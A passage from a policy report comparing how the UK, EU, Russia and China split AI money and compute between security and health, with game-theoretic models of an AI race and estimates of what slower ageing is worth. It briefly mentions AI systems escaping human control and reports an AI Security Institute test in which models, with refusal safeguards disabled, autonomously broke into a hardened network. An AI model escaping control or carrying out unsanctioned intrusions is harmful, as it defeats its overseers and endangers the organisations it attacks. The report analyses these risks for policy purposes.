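| Underwater surveillance | £20 million | Sorting large volumes of sensor data |

These items total £300 million, about 0.1% of the £298 billion that Janes' *UK DIP 2026* (2026) gives for capital and day-to-day defence spending over the period. They greatly understate military AI spending. The ministry plans another £1.8 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web" that uses AI to help connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and the UK government promises more than £5 billion for drones in *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces* (2026). Much of both sums will buy radios, aircraft and other hardware. The ministry expects its AI investment in the early 2030s to be much larger than its spending on specific AI programmes, because most of it will be part of other projects.

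It is therefore hard to say whether security or health gets more. Health would need 30% of the £1 billion compute expansion to match the £300 million named for military AI, and nobody has published health's share. National Technology News' *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy* (2026) describes a larger civilian sum for 2026 to 2030, but that money covers all of science and may overlap with the compute expansion.

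The public commitments on access to the best models favour defence. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the defence secretary and his most senior colleagues promise to seek frontier models for every level of classification "as soon as possible" and to work with the US government on access to American ones. The guidance for the public research machines offers hardware, software and expert help, but contains no similar promise. Defence also has the clearer ring-fenced share. Taskforce RAID, which reports directly to the head of the armed forces, has £100 million reserved for its work.

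### The European Union loosens a civilian rule

Article 7 of the law that founded Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires its research and innovation to focus exclusively on civil applications. A separate European Defence Fund pays for military research. The rule keeps the military out of most Horizon competitions but reserves nothing for medicine, so a cancer project still competes with work on batteries or satellites.

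In December 2025 the EU made an exception. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) cites Russia's war against Ukraine and opens parts of the European Innovation Council, Horizon's fund for start-ups, to military technology. One of the council's schemes may now support products with potential dual-use applications if they also advance civilian use. Another, which buys shares in growing companies, may invest in critical defence technologies.

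The European Innovation Council (2026) put the change into effect on 17 June and opened a €100 million call for defence companies, with up to €30 million for each. It had not yet spent the money, since it expected results in early 2027. No Horizon scheme had funded defence like this before, according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence*. The exception applies only to two schemes for companies and leaves ordinary grants for university hospitals under the civilian rule. But if the council's total budget stays the same, a €30 million stake in a drone maker leaves that much less to invest in biotechnology companies.

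The same law also affects compute. It allows Digital Europe, which funds digital infrastructure, to support dual-use projects under all its objectives, and adds defence to a list of public-interest sectors that begins with health and care. The law's preamble describes AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that the EU plans to co-finance, as key infrastructure for military AI.

EuroHPC JU, the partnership that buys and shares Europe's public supercomputers, manages between 35% and 50% of their capacity, depending on the type of machine. Its *Access to EuroHPC Systems* lists academics, research institutes, public authorities and industry among those who can apply. Access is currently free. No applicant gets privileged treatment, so hospitals and defence researchers have the same formal standing if they meet the conditions of a call. The ADR Association (2025) lists health and life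 science among the strategic sectors of the newer AI factories, which combine supercomputers with training and support. Cybersecurity and space are also on the list.

The gigafactories will have more complicated rules. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU pays for at most 17% of a site's computing infrastructure, and participating governments together must at least match its contribution. The EU and the governments each get computing time in proportion to what they paid. Suppose a gigafactory has 100,000 AI chips and both sides pay 17%. The EU gets the time on 17,000 chips, the governments get the time on another 17,000, and the companies that build and run the site keep 66,000. If health projects win a quarter of the EU's time, they get about 4% of the site's total computing time.

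EuroHPC's governing board must write specific rules for how security projects use the EU's computing time, and separate rules for projects that count as strategic for the EU. Medicine could qualify as strategic, but the regulation doesn't say so. It does guarantee reserved computing resources, with scheduling priority, for EU-funded research projects, which could benefit health researchers a great deal. The guarantee is no longer limited to civilian work, because the December law lets some of the same EU programmes fund dual-use and defence projects. All this is still some way off, since EuroHPC published its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) only at the end of July.

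### Russia: a large promise on ageing

Russia has the most prominent state programme on ageing of the four. President Putin announced a national project called New Technologies for Health Preservation in 2024, and it began in 2025. According to RFE/RL (2024), the project aims to save 175,000 lives by 2030 and to raise the share of treatments that use new medical technology to 10% within five years. RFE/RL also reports that the health ministry asked research institutes for proposals at very short notice.

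The project covers much more than ageing. GxP News' *The government held its first meeting* (2025) reports that at the first committee meeting, the government prioritised tests of biological age, ways to slow cell ageing, personalised cancer drugs, and treatments for heart attacks, diabetes, pain and lung disease. One of the ageing projects is a gene therapy to block RAGE, a receptor that a deputy science minister says triggers cell ageing. Interfax's *Russian scientists plan to start using medications to rejuvenate aging cells* (2025) reports that Tatyana Golikova, the deputy prime minister in charge, expects medicines that rejuvenate ageing cells between 2028 and 2030. That is very optimistic for a new kind of drug, and experts who spoke to the news site Meduza doubted that the project could reach its goals.

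The funding is much less certain than the ambition. The Moscow Times' *Russia Develops 'Anti-Aging Vaccine' Targeting Cellular Aging* (2026) puts the budget at more than 2 trillion roubles ($26.4 billion), but this is a press figure, and only an official budget line would confirm it as enacted funding. By 1 April 2026 the government had spent 9.8% of the money planned for the project that year, compared with 19.8% for national projects as a whole, according to GxP News' *Russia's Federal budget provides 1.5 bln rouble boost for genetic research centres* (2026). One quarter is a short period, though, and research contracts may fall later in the year.

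Basic research on ageing gets little money. In *Stopping the clock* (2025), Novaya Gazeta Europe conservatively estimates that the Russian Science Foundation, a state funder, gave such projects €1.8 million from 2021 to September 2025. That is more than eight times the €215,000 it gave in the previous five years, but less than half a percent of what it awarded for all subjects in 2024 alone. The largest grants for ageing research may not be awarded through open competition. The Moscow Times' *Russia Boosts Funding for Aging and Longevity Research as Putin Ponders Immortality* (2025) describes a 2025 award to a project led by Maria Vorontsova, whom media reports identify as Putin's eldest daughter. The award was made under a programme that pays up to 30 million roubles, far more than the foundation's regular grants.

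Meduza traced the national project to Mikhail Kovalchuk, a friend of Putin who heads the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre. If Meduza is right, ageing became a state priority more because one man had access to the president than because anyone compared the needs of Russian patients. Since this is a medical programme rather than an AI programme, it offers almost no evidence of how Russia would divide a powerful model's capability between security and health.

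#### The Putin–Xi exchange

On 3 September 2025, at a military parade in Beijing, a live microphone picked up Putin and Xi Jinping talking about long life. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, Putin said that medicine and technology would let people feel ever younger and "even achieve immortality", and Xi said that some people born this century might live to 150. In other press translations, Putin also said that doctors could keep replacing human organs. Reuters released the footage, then withdrew it after China's state broadcaster revoked the licence.

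The conversation is weak evidence of what either leader would do with advanced AI. Both men were in their seventies, and people of that age talk about health whether or not they plan to spend more public money on it. Putin's interest does fit Russian policy, because the national project includes bioprinting organs, but he had announced that project a year earlier, so his remark adds little. The known investment is also small. Kyiv Post, citing the newspaper Kommersant, puts Russian investment in bioprinting and related work at just over 57 million roubles, or about $633,000.

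The evidence for China is even weaker. The State Council published AI Plus, the government's main plan for using AI, eight days before the parade. Its health passage is about diagnosis and insurance, and the plan does not include extending human life to 150 as a goal, even if Xi hopes AI will do so.

### What the four cases have in common

The table compares the best public evidence on the four measures. An empty record on one side does not mean zero spending.

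| Measure | China | United Kingdom | European Union | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No sums for health or security in the AI Plus passages | £300 million in named military AI; health AI total unknown | €100 million defence call; health AI total unknown | 2 trillion roubles for health, unconfirmed; military AI unknown |
| Compute | Planned national network, no reserved shares | Civilian machines known, military ones not | Open competitions; special rules to come for security | Unknown |
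| Best model | Support for open-source models | Defence seeks early access to US models | Free computing time for developers of open models | Unknown |
| Leaders' attention | Health as a public service; security as part of governance | Defence leaders treat AI as urgent | Defence recently added to civilian programmes | Ageing unusually prominent |

Regime type predicts little here. China and Russia are both authoritarian, but China's plan is mostly about bringing existing medicine to more people, while Russia's is partly about slowing ageing itself. A small circle around a leader can apparently push an unusual health goal to the top of the agenda, as seems to have happened in Moscow, but it is less clear that the goal then gets much money. The British and EU governments are easier to study because they publish access rules and some separate AI figures, but they do not necessarily devote more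 to health.

Outside threats have a more consistent effect. British defence leaders and EU lawmakers both cite the war in Ukraine as a reason to move faster on military technology, and the EU has changed a civilian research rule because of it. Neither government announced a cut to medical AI as a result. Any shift away from medical AI may come more slowly, as defence projects become eligible for funds and computers that were once reserved for civilian use. Russia is a partial counterexample, since it launched its health project during a war. Without figures for military AI, nobody can tell whether health would have received more if there had been no war.

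The way a government organises research probably has its greatest effect on whether outsiders notice a shift between health and security. The EU had to amend a law before Horizon money could go to defence start-ups. In China, a company or university can move from hospital work to army work without any change in the law. The United States is in between. Medicine and nuclear weapons share one Genesis Mission platform, but the weapons challenges have separate funding. Formal separation helps medical researchers only up to a point, because a civilian programme can still spend very little on health.

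These figures don't support a ranking of the four governments. Britain's £300 million is a four-year plan for AI alone, Russia's 2 trillion roubles is a reported budget for medicine of all kinds, and the EU's figures leave out most of what its 27 member states spend on hospitals and armies. A fair comparison would need each government's AI spending and computing time, sorted by purpose and including classified work. The EU may eventually supply a small part of this data, because each gigafactory must report every January on how the EU's share of its computing time was used, but the regulation does not require a separate figure for health.

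## Why would a government put security first?

The main argument for putting security first is that a state that loses a decisive contest with a rival may never recover, whereas medical research that starts a year late can still produce its cures. Those cures come too late for people who die during that year, but a government that fears defeat will probably accept the delay.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for putting security first in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on governments, he expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) to make the entire US arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. He thinks a lead of months could decide a war. He also warns of new threats, including superhuman hacking, weapons based on synthetic biology, drone swarms that could destroy US nuclear forces in a surprise attack,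 and AI systems that escape human control. He would therefore have the first superintelligent systems work on countermeasures.

A government can put security first without wanting dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that no higher authority protects states from one another. Threats can appear without warning and allies may not help, so states try to preserve their relative power. A cautious government that expects a rival to use AI for weapons might put most of its own capacity into defence, even if it would rather use that capacity to cure cancer.

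Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop civilian uses once the danger has passed. His precedents are nuclear power, which flourished as a private industry after the government had built the bomb, and Boeing, which made bombers before it made the 707 airliner. Progress in health would then depend less on health's share of the state's computing cluster than on how soon the state let companies use the technology.

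In both precedents, civilian use came years after military use. The United States had the bomb in 1945, and Aschenbrenner dates the heyday of civilian nuclear power to the 1960s and 1970s. The B-29 bomber flew in the Second World War, and the 707 entered airline service in 1958. AI could move to civilian work much faster, since chips used to search for software flaws can quickly be switched to running drug-design software. But Aschenbrenner gives no test for when the danger has passed, and a security agency that holds most of the cluster will usually be able to name another threat.

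Medical researchers would still have older models in the meantime. Aschenbrenner expects open models, which anyone can download, to lag a couple of years behind the frontier and help spread its benefits. In cybersecurity, at least, the gap is now smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that recent open models perform about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A short gap is good for hospitals, but it also means a state's lead may not last, which strengthens the case for using that lead on security straight away.

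### Aschenbrenner's prediction and his recommendation

Aschenbrenner's main claim, which he calls "descriptive", is that a government project will begin by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to see superintelligence as a military technology and refuse to leave it to start-ups. He also recommends such a project, although he isn't confident that the government would run it competently. He would prefer it to start early, so that officials had a couple of years to secure the laboratories and organise a chain of command. The prediction and the recommendation need different evidence, because officials might start a project in a panic even if it made the country less safe, or never start one that would make it safer.

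The recommendation also gives health a role in foreign policy. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they give up their own projects and accept limits on dual-use applications. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, which offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Medicine would be an obvious benefit to include, but a project that did no health work in its first year would have little of it to offer.

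Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts that AI will be essential to armies but rejects the prediction that governments will therefore take over its development. Armies also depend on electricity, steel and computing, which governments mostly buy from private suppliers. A government can protect the design of a bomber by keeping the last few production steps secret, without taking over the power stations. Nuclear weapons are unusual because states control so much of the supply chain. Tabarrok expects AI to be more like electricity, because a general model needs special tools and secret data before it is much use as a weapon, and armies already know how to guard such tools and data.

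Defenders of the security-first view can reply that a thief can copy a model's weights but not a power station. Aschenbrenner doubts that companies can stop a determined foreign state without help from US intelligence. Recent models also need fewer added tools than those of 2024, and for some cyber operations the model now provides most of the offensive capability. In AISI's latest cyber test, the models received a goal and network access but no plan, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they built or repaired their own tools.

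Tabarrok has been right about ownership so far, since governments are still customers as of December 2026. He and Aschenbrenner also disagree less than they seem to, because Aschenbrenner would count an arrangement like the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing or Lockheed Martin as a government project.

### How soon cyber capability becomes useful

Cyber operations probably give a government its best reason to act early, because it can use a model that finds software flaws as soon as the model is running, whereas a new drug needs years of trials.

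For its latest test, AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model always failed. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for the newer of the two successful models, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for the other.

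A real attack would be harder in several ways. The test network was small, had no human defenders, and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than it intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but AISI considers it a conservative estimate of what the models can do. The test is good evidence that a state could use a new model for cyber operations within days, but much weaker evidence of what it would achieve against an alert rival.

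A government that waits to use a new model could fall behind its rivals if progress continues at its recent pace. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models then beat that trend. At the 4.7-month rate, a government that left a model unused for a year could face rivals whose models handled tasks about six times as long.

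The same cyber skills serve attack and defence, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges. In September 2026 OpenAI gave a model its highest cyber rating for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this rating means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave a small group of testers first access to its most advanced cyber functions and planned to give more defenders access later. A private company is therefore following a version of Aschenbrenner's order, in which defence is among the first uses.

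Defenders also need a head start because they still have to fix a flaw after finding it. If a government's model finds 1,000 flaws in hospital software over a weekend, the hospitals may need months to install the repairs, and an attacker needs only one flaw they haven't fixed. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with such flaws within hours.

None of this shows that security needs most of the cluster. At $168 each, 10,000 runs like AISI's would cost about $1.7 million, which is very little for a government. Real networks would cost more to test, but a small part of the cluster might still be enough for the most urgent defensive work. Competition with a rival is a harder problem, because each side may try to match whatever the other adds, leaving no fixed amount of security work to finish.

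### A two-state model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how two governments that both want cures could end up spending most of their capacity on security. Each state has a cluster of the same size. It puts a share *s* of it into security and the rest into health, while its rival puts a share *r* into security. Each state then gets this many points:

**10 · s/(s + r) + 5 · √(1 − s)**

The first term is a security contest worth 10 points, which the states divide in proportion to their effort. If both make the same effort, each gets 5 points, whether that effort is large or small. The second term is the benefit from health research. The square root gives it diminishing returns, so a quarter of the cluster produces half the maximum benefit.

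A state should move capacity into security as long as it gains more security points than it loses in health points. A small increase in *s* gains security points at a rate of 10*r*/(*s* + *r*)² and loses health points at a rate of 2.5/√(1 − *s*). In equilibrium, neither state can do better by changing its share alone, so the two rates are equal. With *s* = *r*, this simplifies to *s*² + *s* = 1, which gives a share of about 0.62. Each state gets 8.09 points, 5 from security and 3.09 from health.

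Both states would prefer to keep their security shares at 0.10, where each gets 9.74. The table shows what happens if state A then does what is best for itself and state B responds.

| Situation | A's security share | B's security share | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9.74 | 9.74 |
| A switches | 0.45 | 0.10 | 11.89 | 6.58 |
| B responds | 0.45 | 0.61 | 7.95 | 8.90 |
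| Equilibrium | 0.62 | 0.62 | 8.09 | 8.09 |

This is a security dilemma. What one state does to make itself safer makes the other less safe, and the other's response cancels the gain. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote a classic analysis of it in the 1970s. Neither state in the table wanted to attack anyone, but both finish with the 5 security points they started with and about a third less health benefit. State B's best response would be the same if A had switched only because it feared that B was about to switch.

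How much a state values health strongly affects the share of capability it devotes to security. If both states double the weight they place on health from 5 to 10, the equilibrium security share falls from 0.62 to about 0.39. If only one state doubles it, that state's share falls to about 0.37, while its rival's falls only to 0.60. The state that values health more gets more of what it wants from medicine but accounts for only 38% of the two states' combined security effort. A government can therefore satisfy public demand for cures more easily when its rival's public wants them too.

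A modest limit may also be easier to keep than a strict one. At shares of 0.30, each state gets 9.18 points, which is less than at 0.10 but still well above 8.09. A state can gain at most 0.65 points by breaking that limit, compared with 2.15 for breaking the limit of 0.10.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats all security work as a threat to the other side. If state A repairs its own hospital networks, state B is no less safe but still loses points. The dilemma would be milder if each state could see that the other was working only on defence. This is difficult to see with AI because a model searching for flaws to repair does much the same work as one searching for flaws to exploit.

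The model also leaves out spillovers, the benefits that research brings to people who didn't pay for it. A published cure helps patients in both countries, so each government might do less health research and wait for the other's results. Work on vaccines against engineered viruses would count towards both terms of the formula, which could reduce the trade-off between security and health.

The largest omission is a danger that both states share. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that either race to superintelligence or pause. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe does harm *C* on the same scale. As a rough illustration, a state certain to win would expect 0.85 − 0.15*C* from racing, which is negative once *C* exceeds about 5.7.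 Roussel and colleagues find that pausing can be in both states' interest if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always falls behind. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence is dangerous enough to create a trust dilemma instead, in which each state will hold back if it believes the other will, so mutual restraint can last. Which model applies depends on whether a government thinks that building superintelligence alone would be a victory or a disaster.

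Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls a race to AGI "a suicide race" because nobody knows how to control the result (*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, 2024). He proposes controllable AI tools for medicine, science and defence instead. Aschenbrenner also takes the control problem seriously, but he wants a government project with a clear lead, so that it can slow down and fix safety problems. That plan works only if the lead is long enough to give some of it up, and a gap of a few months wouldn't leave much time for safety work.

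Finally, the states in the model choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose every year and agree to keep security at 0.10. If one state breaks the agreement unnoticed for a year, and both then move to 0.62 permanently, the state that broke it gains 2.15 points in the first year and loses 1.65 in every later year. By the end of the third year, it is worse off than if it had kept the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar point about AI agreements: the first state to break one might have only about a 50% chance of winning the resulting race if the other notices quickly, but a much better chance if it builds a large lead first. A supporter of security first could reply that early superintelligence might settle the contest within a year, before the other state could punish the violation.

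### Would a national project provoke its rival?

Aschenbrenner wants a government project partly to win the race against authoritarian powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that if the United States sought a decisive advantage through an AI Manhattan Project, a rival would probably take hostile countermeasures, undermining the stability the project was supposed to protect. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this, since he expects the project's data centres to need protection from sabotage or outright attack.

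Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, are much more sympathetic to such a project. In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, they say the Army should help build and guard AI infrastructure. Yet they too worry about speeding up an arms race, and they want the teams guarding the sites to manage what adversaries think the United States is doing. That would be hard to combine with secrecy, because a rival that can't see inside a project may assume the worst.

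The usual reason given is that a rival is already racing to build advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a US pause would give China the advantage, citing Alibaba's announcement of a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's investment plan is weak evidence of what the Chinese military would do with a finished system, but it suggests that some Chinese work would continue whatever the US government chose.

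In the two-state model, both sides of this argument are partly right. A state chooses 0.45 for security even when its rival holds security at 0.10, and 0.62 when the rival also chooses 0.62. Most of its security effort would therefore happen anyway, and the rest is a response to the rival's build-up. In reality, the size of that response depends on what each government can observe about the other and whether it fears a surprise. A sudden secret project seems likely to do more harm on both counts than an expansion of cyber defence announced in advance.

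### Manhattan or Apollo?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright made a similar call in July 2025. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that the Apollo space programme would be a better model even for a government that cares mainly about power. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so the objection comes from inside the security establishment.

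By Chessen and Martell's figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo both cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, which would be roughly $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon. Apollo was public and civilian, and produced guidance and propulsion technology that the armed forces could also use. Chessen and Martell think AI is valuable in so many fields that the country that spreads it most widely will gain more than the one that invents it first. They would have an American programme work on education, health care delivery, government services and cyber defence, and invest heavily in safety research and protection against theft.

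Chessen and Martell also argue that secrecy would reduce public trust. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but its association with weapons and the public's fear of radiation slowed its adoption. Patients might be just as wary of a medical system developed in a classified military project. They also doubt that the United States would win a contest of huge construction projects, because China is so good at them.

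Advocates of security first can accept most of this and still disagree about what should come first. Wide adoption builds national power over decades, while Aschenbrenner worries about a period of months in which one state might disarm another. A public programme would also be easier to spy on. Apollo was also a contest with the Soviet Union, so calling a programme civilian doesn't remove the rivalry. If superintelligence quickly produces a decisive weapon, the Apollo model would be too slow, but if its military value depends on thousands of ordinary applications, a secret project would hold the country back. The cyber results support Aschenbrenner on speed, but they don't show that hacking alone could give one state lasting dominance, which his argument also depends on.

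The choice may be less stark in practice. Kwon and Jensen call their proposal a second Manhattan Project, but think AI now needs a large network of companies more than it needs isolated groups of scientists. An Apollo-style programme would not guarantee much medical research either. Chessen and Martell's health example is better delivery of care, and they reserve no share of money or compute for finding new treatments.

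### Exempting national security from a pause

A government that feared the AI race might pause the development of frontier AI but exempt its own security agencies. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that this could push AI work from the civilian sector into the military. He thinks the result might be more emphasis on destructive uses, less transparency and democratic oversight, a greater risk that a small group seizes power, and perhaps less competent work on keeping AI under control. He presents this as one of many ways a pause could go wrong and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

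The effect on health could be large even if no official wanted to harm it. Suppose companies run 90% of a country's frontier training and security agencies run the other 10%. A pause that exempts the agencies stops the 90%, so hospitals that want a newer model depend on what the agencies choose to release. Some of the companies' researchers and chips would probably move to the exempt projects, since only those would still be doing frontier work.

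A security-first government would answer that it can't stop its own work unless it knows its rivals have stopped theirs. Bostrom recognises the problem of cheating, and thinks an international ban with effective verification might avoid the push towards military work. He thinks such a ban has other risks, including that it could become permanent and deny people the medical benefits of superintelligence.

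Governments could also write a narrower exemption that lets security agencies run existing models for cyber defence but not train new ones. The agencies could then keep repairing networks during the pause without becoming the only source of more powerful AI. Rivals would still need a way to check that no one was secretly training new models. Without one, a government that puts security first would probably insist on the broad exemption, and health researchers would have to wait for whatever it declassified.

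## What would a government gain from health and ageing research, and how soon?

Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, and most of them come from diseases that become more common with age. Longer, healthier lives could be worth trillions of dollars to a country's citizens, but little of that value would reach the treasury, and much of it would arrive after the ministers who backed the research had left office.

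### How economists value longer lives

Years of life have no market price, so economists estimate their value from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,150 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $11.5 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies already use it to judge regulations.

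In *The economic value of targeting aging*, Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) applied the method to ageing, using $11.5 million as the average for American adults of working age. The people in their model decide how much to work, spend and save based on their expected health and remaining years. A future year is worth more to them if they will be healthy and have money and free time, and less if it is far off or they may not live to see it. The table shows what they would pay for a first one-year gain.

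| What changes | Gain | Worth at age 20 | Worth at age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life, health declines as before | One year of life | $141,500 | $257,700 |
| Better health, same length of life | One year of healthy life | $328,500 | $536,900 |
| Slower ageing, which improves both | One year of life | $262,600 | $378,500 |

Longer life without better health is worth the least. Scott and colleagues name this case after the Struldbruggs, the immortals in *Gulliver's Travels* who grow ever more frail. Slower ageing is worth more because good health makes extra years more enjoyable, and extra years give people more time to enjoy good health. The value of each further year also falls more slowly. At age 60, the tenth extra year from slower ageing is worth 11% less than the first, compared with 25% less if health declines as before.

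Adding up these sums for everyone alive in the United States in 2017, and for people not yet born, gives $37.6 trillion for one extra year of life expectancy and $366.8 trillion for ten. The ten-year gain is equivalent to $7.2 trillion a year, about a third of US output in 2019. Scott, Ashwin and colleagues later found in *International gains to achieving healthy longevity* that one extra year would be worth 4% to 5% of output annually across a range of countries, which roughly agrees with the original US estimate of about 3.5%.

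Slowing ageing looks better than curing any single disease because people face competing risks. Someone who survives cancer at 75 may have a stroke at 77. *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging* cites a projection that eliminating cancer would add only about 2.2 years to average lifespan. A drug that delayed cancer, strokes and dementia together would add more than the sum of the gains from delaying each one alone.

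The trillion-dollar estimates depend on generous assumptions. In the model, ageing slows immediately and for everyone. An earlier study, which assumed a gradual improvement, valued 2.2 extra years at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. After matching its age range, discount rate and value of life, Scott and colleagues still get $21 trillion for two years, and they attribute the remaining difference to the earlier study's gradual improvement. Sinclair, one of the coauthors, is also a prominent advocate of ageing research. The ranking of the three cases seems more reliable than the dollar amounts, which Scott and colleagues acknowledge are sensitive to how they set up the model.

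### What would reach the treasury?

The $37.6 trillion is an estimate of what people would be willing to pay, but they would not actually pay it. A retired woman of 70 might value an extra healthy year at $380,000, but the treasury would collect only the tax on what she spent that year, and would also pay her pension. *Ten commandments for the future of ageing research in the UK* reports that longer lives added $3.2 trillion a year to US "national wealth" between 1970 and 2000, but that figure is also based on willingness to pay, and most of it was never income that a government could tax.

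Whether longer life helps or hurts public budgets depends largely on when people retire. Suppose everyone starts work at 20, retires at 65 and dies at 80, and the population is steady. There are then three workers for each pensioner, and a pension of 40% of the average wage costs each worker 13% of their pay. Now suppose slower ageing adds ten years of life:

- If people still retire at 65, there are only 1.8 workers per pensioner, and the cost rises to 22% of pay.
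- If people retire at 75, there are 3.7 workers per pensioner, and the cost falls to 11%.
- The cost stays at 13% if people retire at 72 and a half, so they must work for three-quarters of the extra years.

If government-funded research helps people live longer, it could also lead to a pension crisis, because raising the retirement age is unpopular even among people healthy enough to work.

Care costs depend on whether people spend fewer years ill or just become ill later. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* describes an older view that longer lives would inevitably bring more years of chronic illness and eventually economic collapse. The rival view, proposed in 1980, is that the first symptoms of old age can be delayed by more than death, so people spend fewer years ill. The long-run evidence doesn't clearly support either view. Scott and colleagues find that the healthy share of life has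 stayed roughly constant, so years of illness have grown along with years of health.

Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, consider a middle case in which decline starts 20 years later but lasts as long as it does now. They estimate that income per person would rise by more than 50%, with about 25 percentage points coming from a smaller share of dependents and another 25 from the productivity of a larger population. The first gain is fairly straightforward if people work longer. The second assumes that larger populations make everyone more productive, which is harder to establish. The state would still pay for each person's final illness, but 20 years later, when the economy is larger.

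### Support at home and standing abroad

Voters support medical advances more than they support extending the average life to 120. Kuruc and Manley cite a 2013 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans said that medical advances that prolong life are generally good. Only 41% thought that slowing ageing so the average person lived to at least 120 would be good for society, and 51% disagreed. In a 2022 poll by another firm, 69% supported research to treat ageing after it was described to respondents as the root cause of cancer, dementia and heart disease, but only 50% wanted more funding for that research to be a government priority.

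The difference in wording probably explains much of the difference in support. A government that wanted public backing for ageing research would win more of it by promising less dementia than by promising longer life. Kuruc and Manley attribute some of the resistance to bias. Ageing feels normal, so people notice the possible harms of changing it more than the harm it already does. If people already stayed healthy for 20 years longer, they argue, hardly anyone would propose making everyone age sooner to give life more meaning.

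Medicine has a diplomatic advantage over most other uses of a powerful model, because a government can share a drug with other countries without sharing the model that designed it. The government would gain mainly goodwill, since rivals' citizens could also use a published cure. A government that measured success by its lead over a rival would consider the rival's benefit a drawback.

### Amodei's compressed century

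Dario Amodei thinks the benefits could come much sooner than the history of medicine suggests. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He counts those years from the arrival of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects this AI to do the work of a senior biologist, which includes designing experiments, directing laboratory robots and inventing new methods as well as analysing data.

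Amodei starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. He gives CRISPR as an example. Biologists had known about this bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Because the same few people often make such discoveries, and often could have made them earlier, Amodei thinks talent is scarcer than laboratory time. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. He guesses that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold, but doubts that it could rise a hundredfold, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and cells grow at their own speed.

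Amodei's list of likely results includes preventing Alzheimer's, eliminating most cancer and doubling human lifespan to about 150. He points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but acknowledges that much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood. Slowing ageing is a different biological problem, so the earlier gain is weak evidence for a second doubling. Amodei also expects the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the US programmes for pensions and older people's health care, to improve radically. That would require many people to work well past 65.

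Inferring the value of talent from successful discoveries is also risky, because a list of breakthroughs leaves out brilliant ideas that failed in the laboratory and so may understate how much depends on trial and error. A new tool can also take years to produce a treatment. Researchers turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012, but the first medicine based on it won approval only in late 2023. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI. He calls his predictions guesses and expects many details to be wrong.

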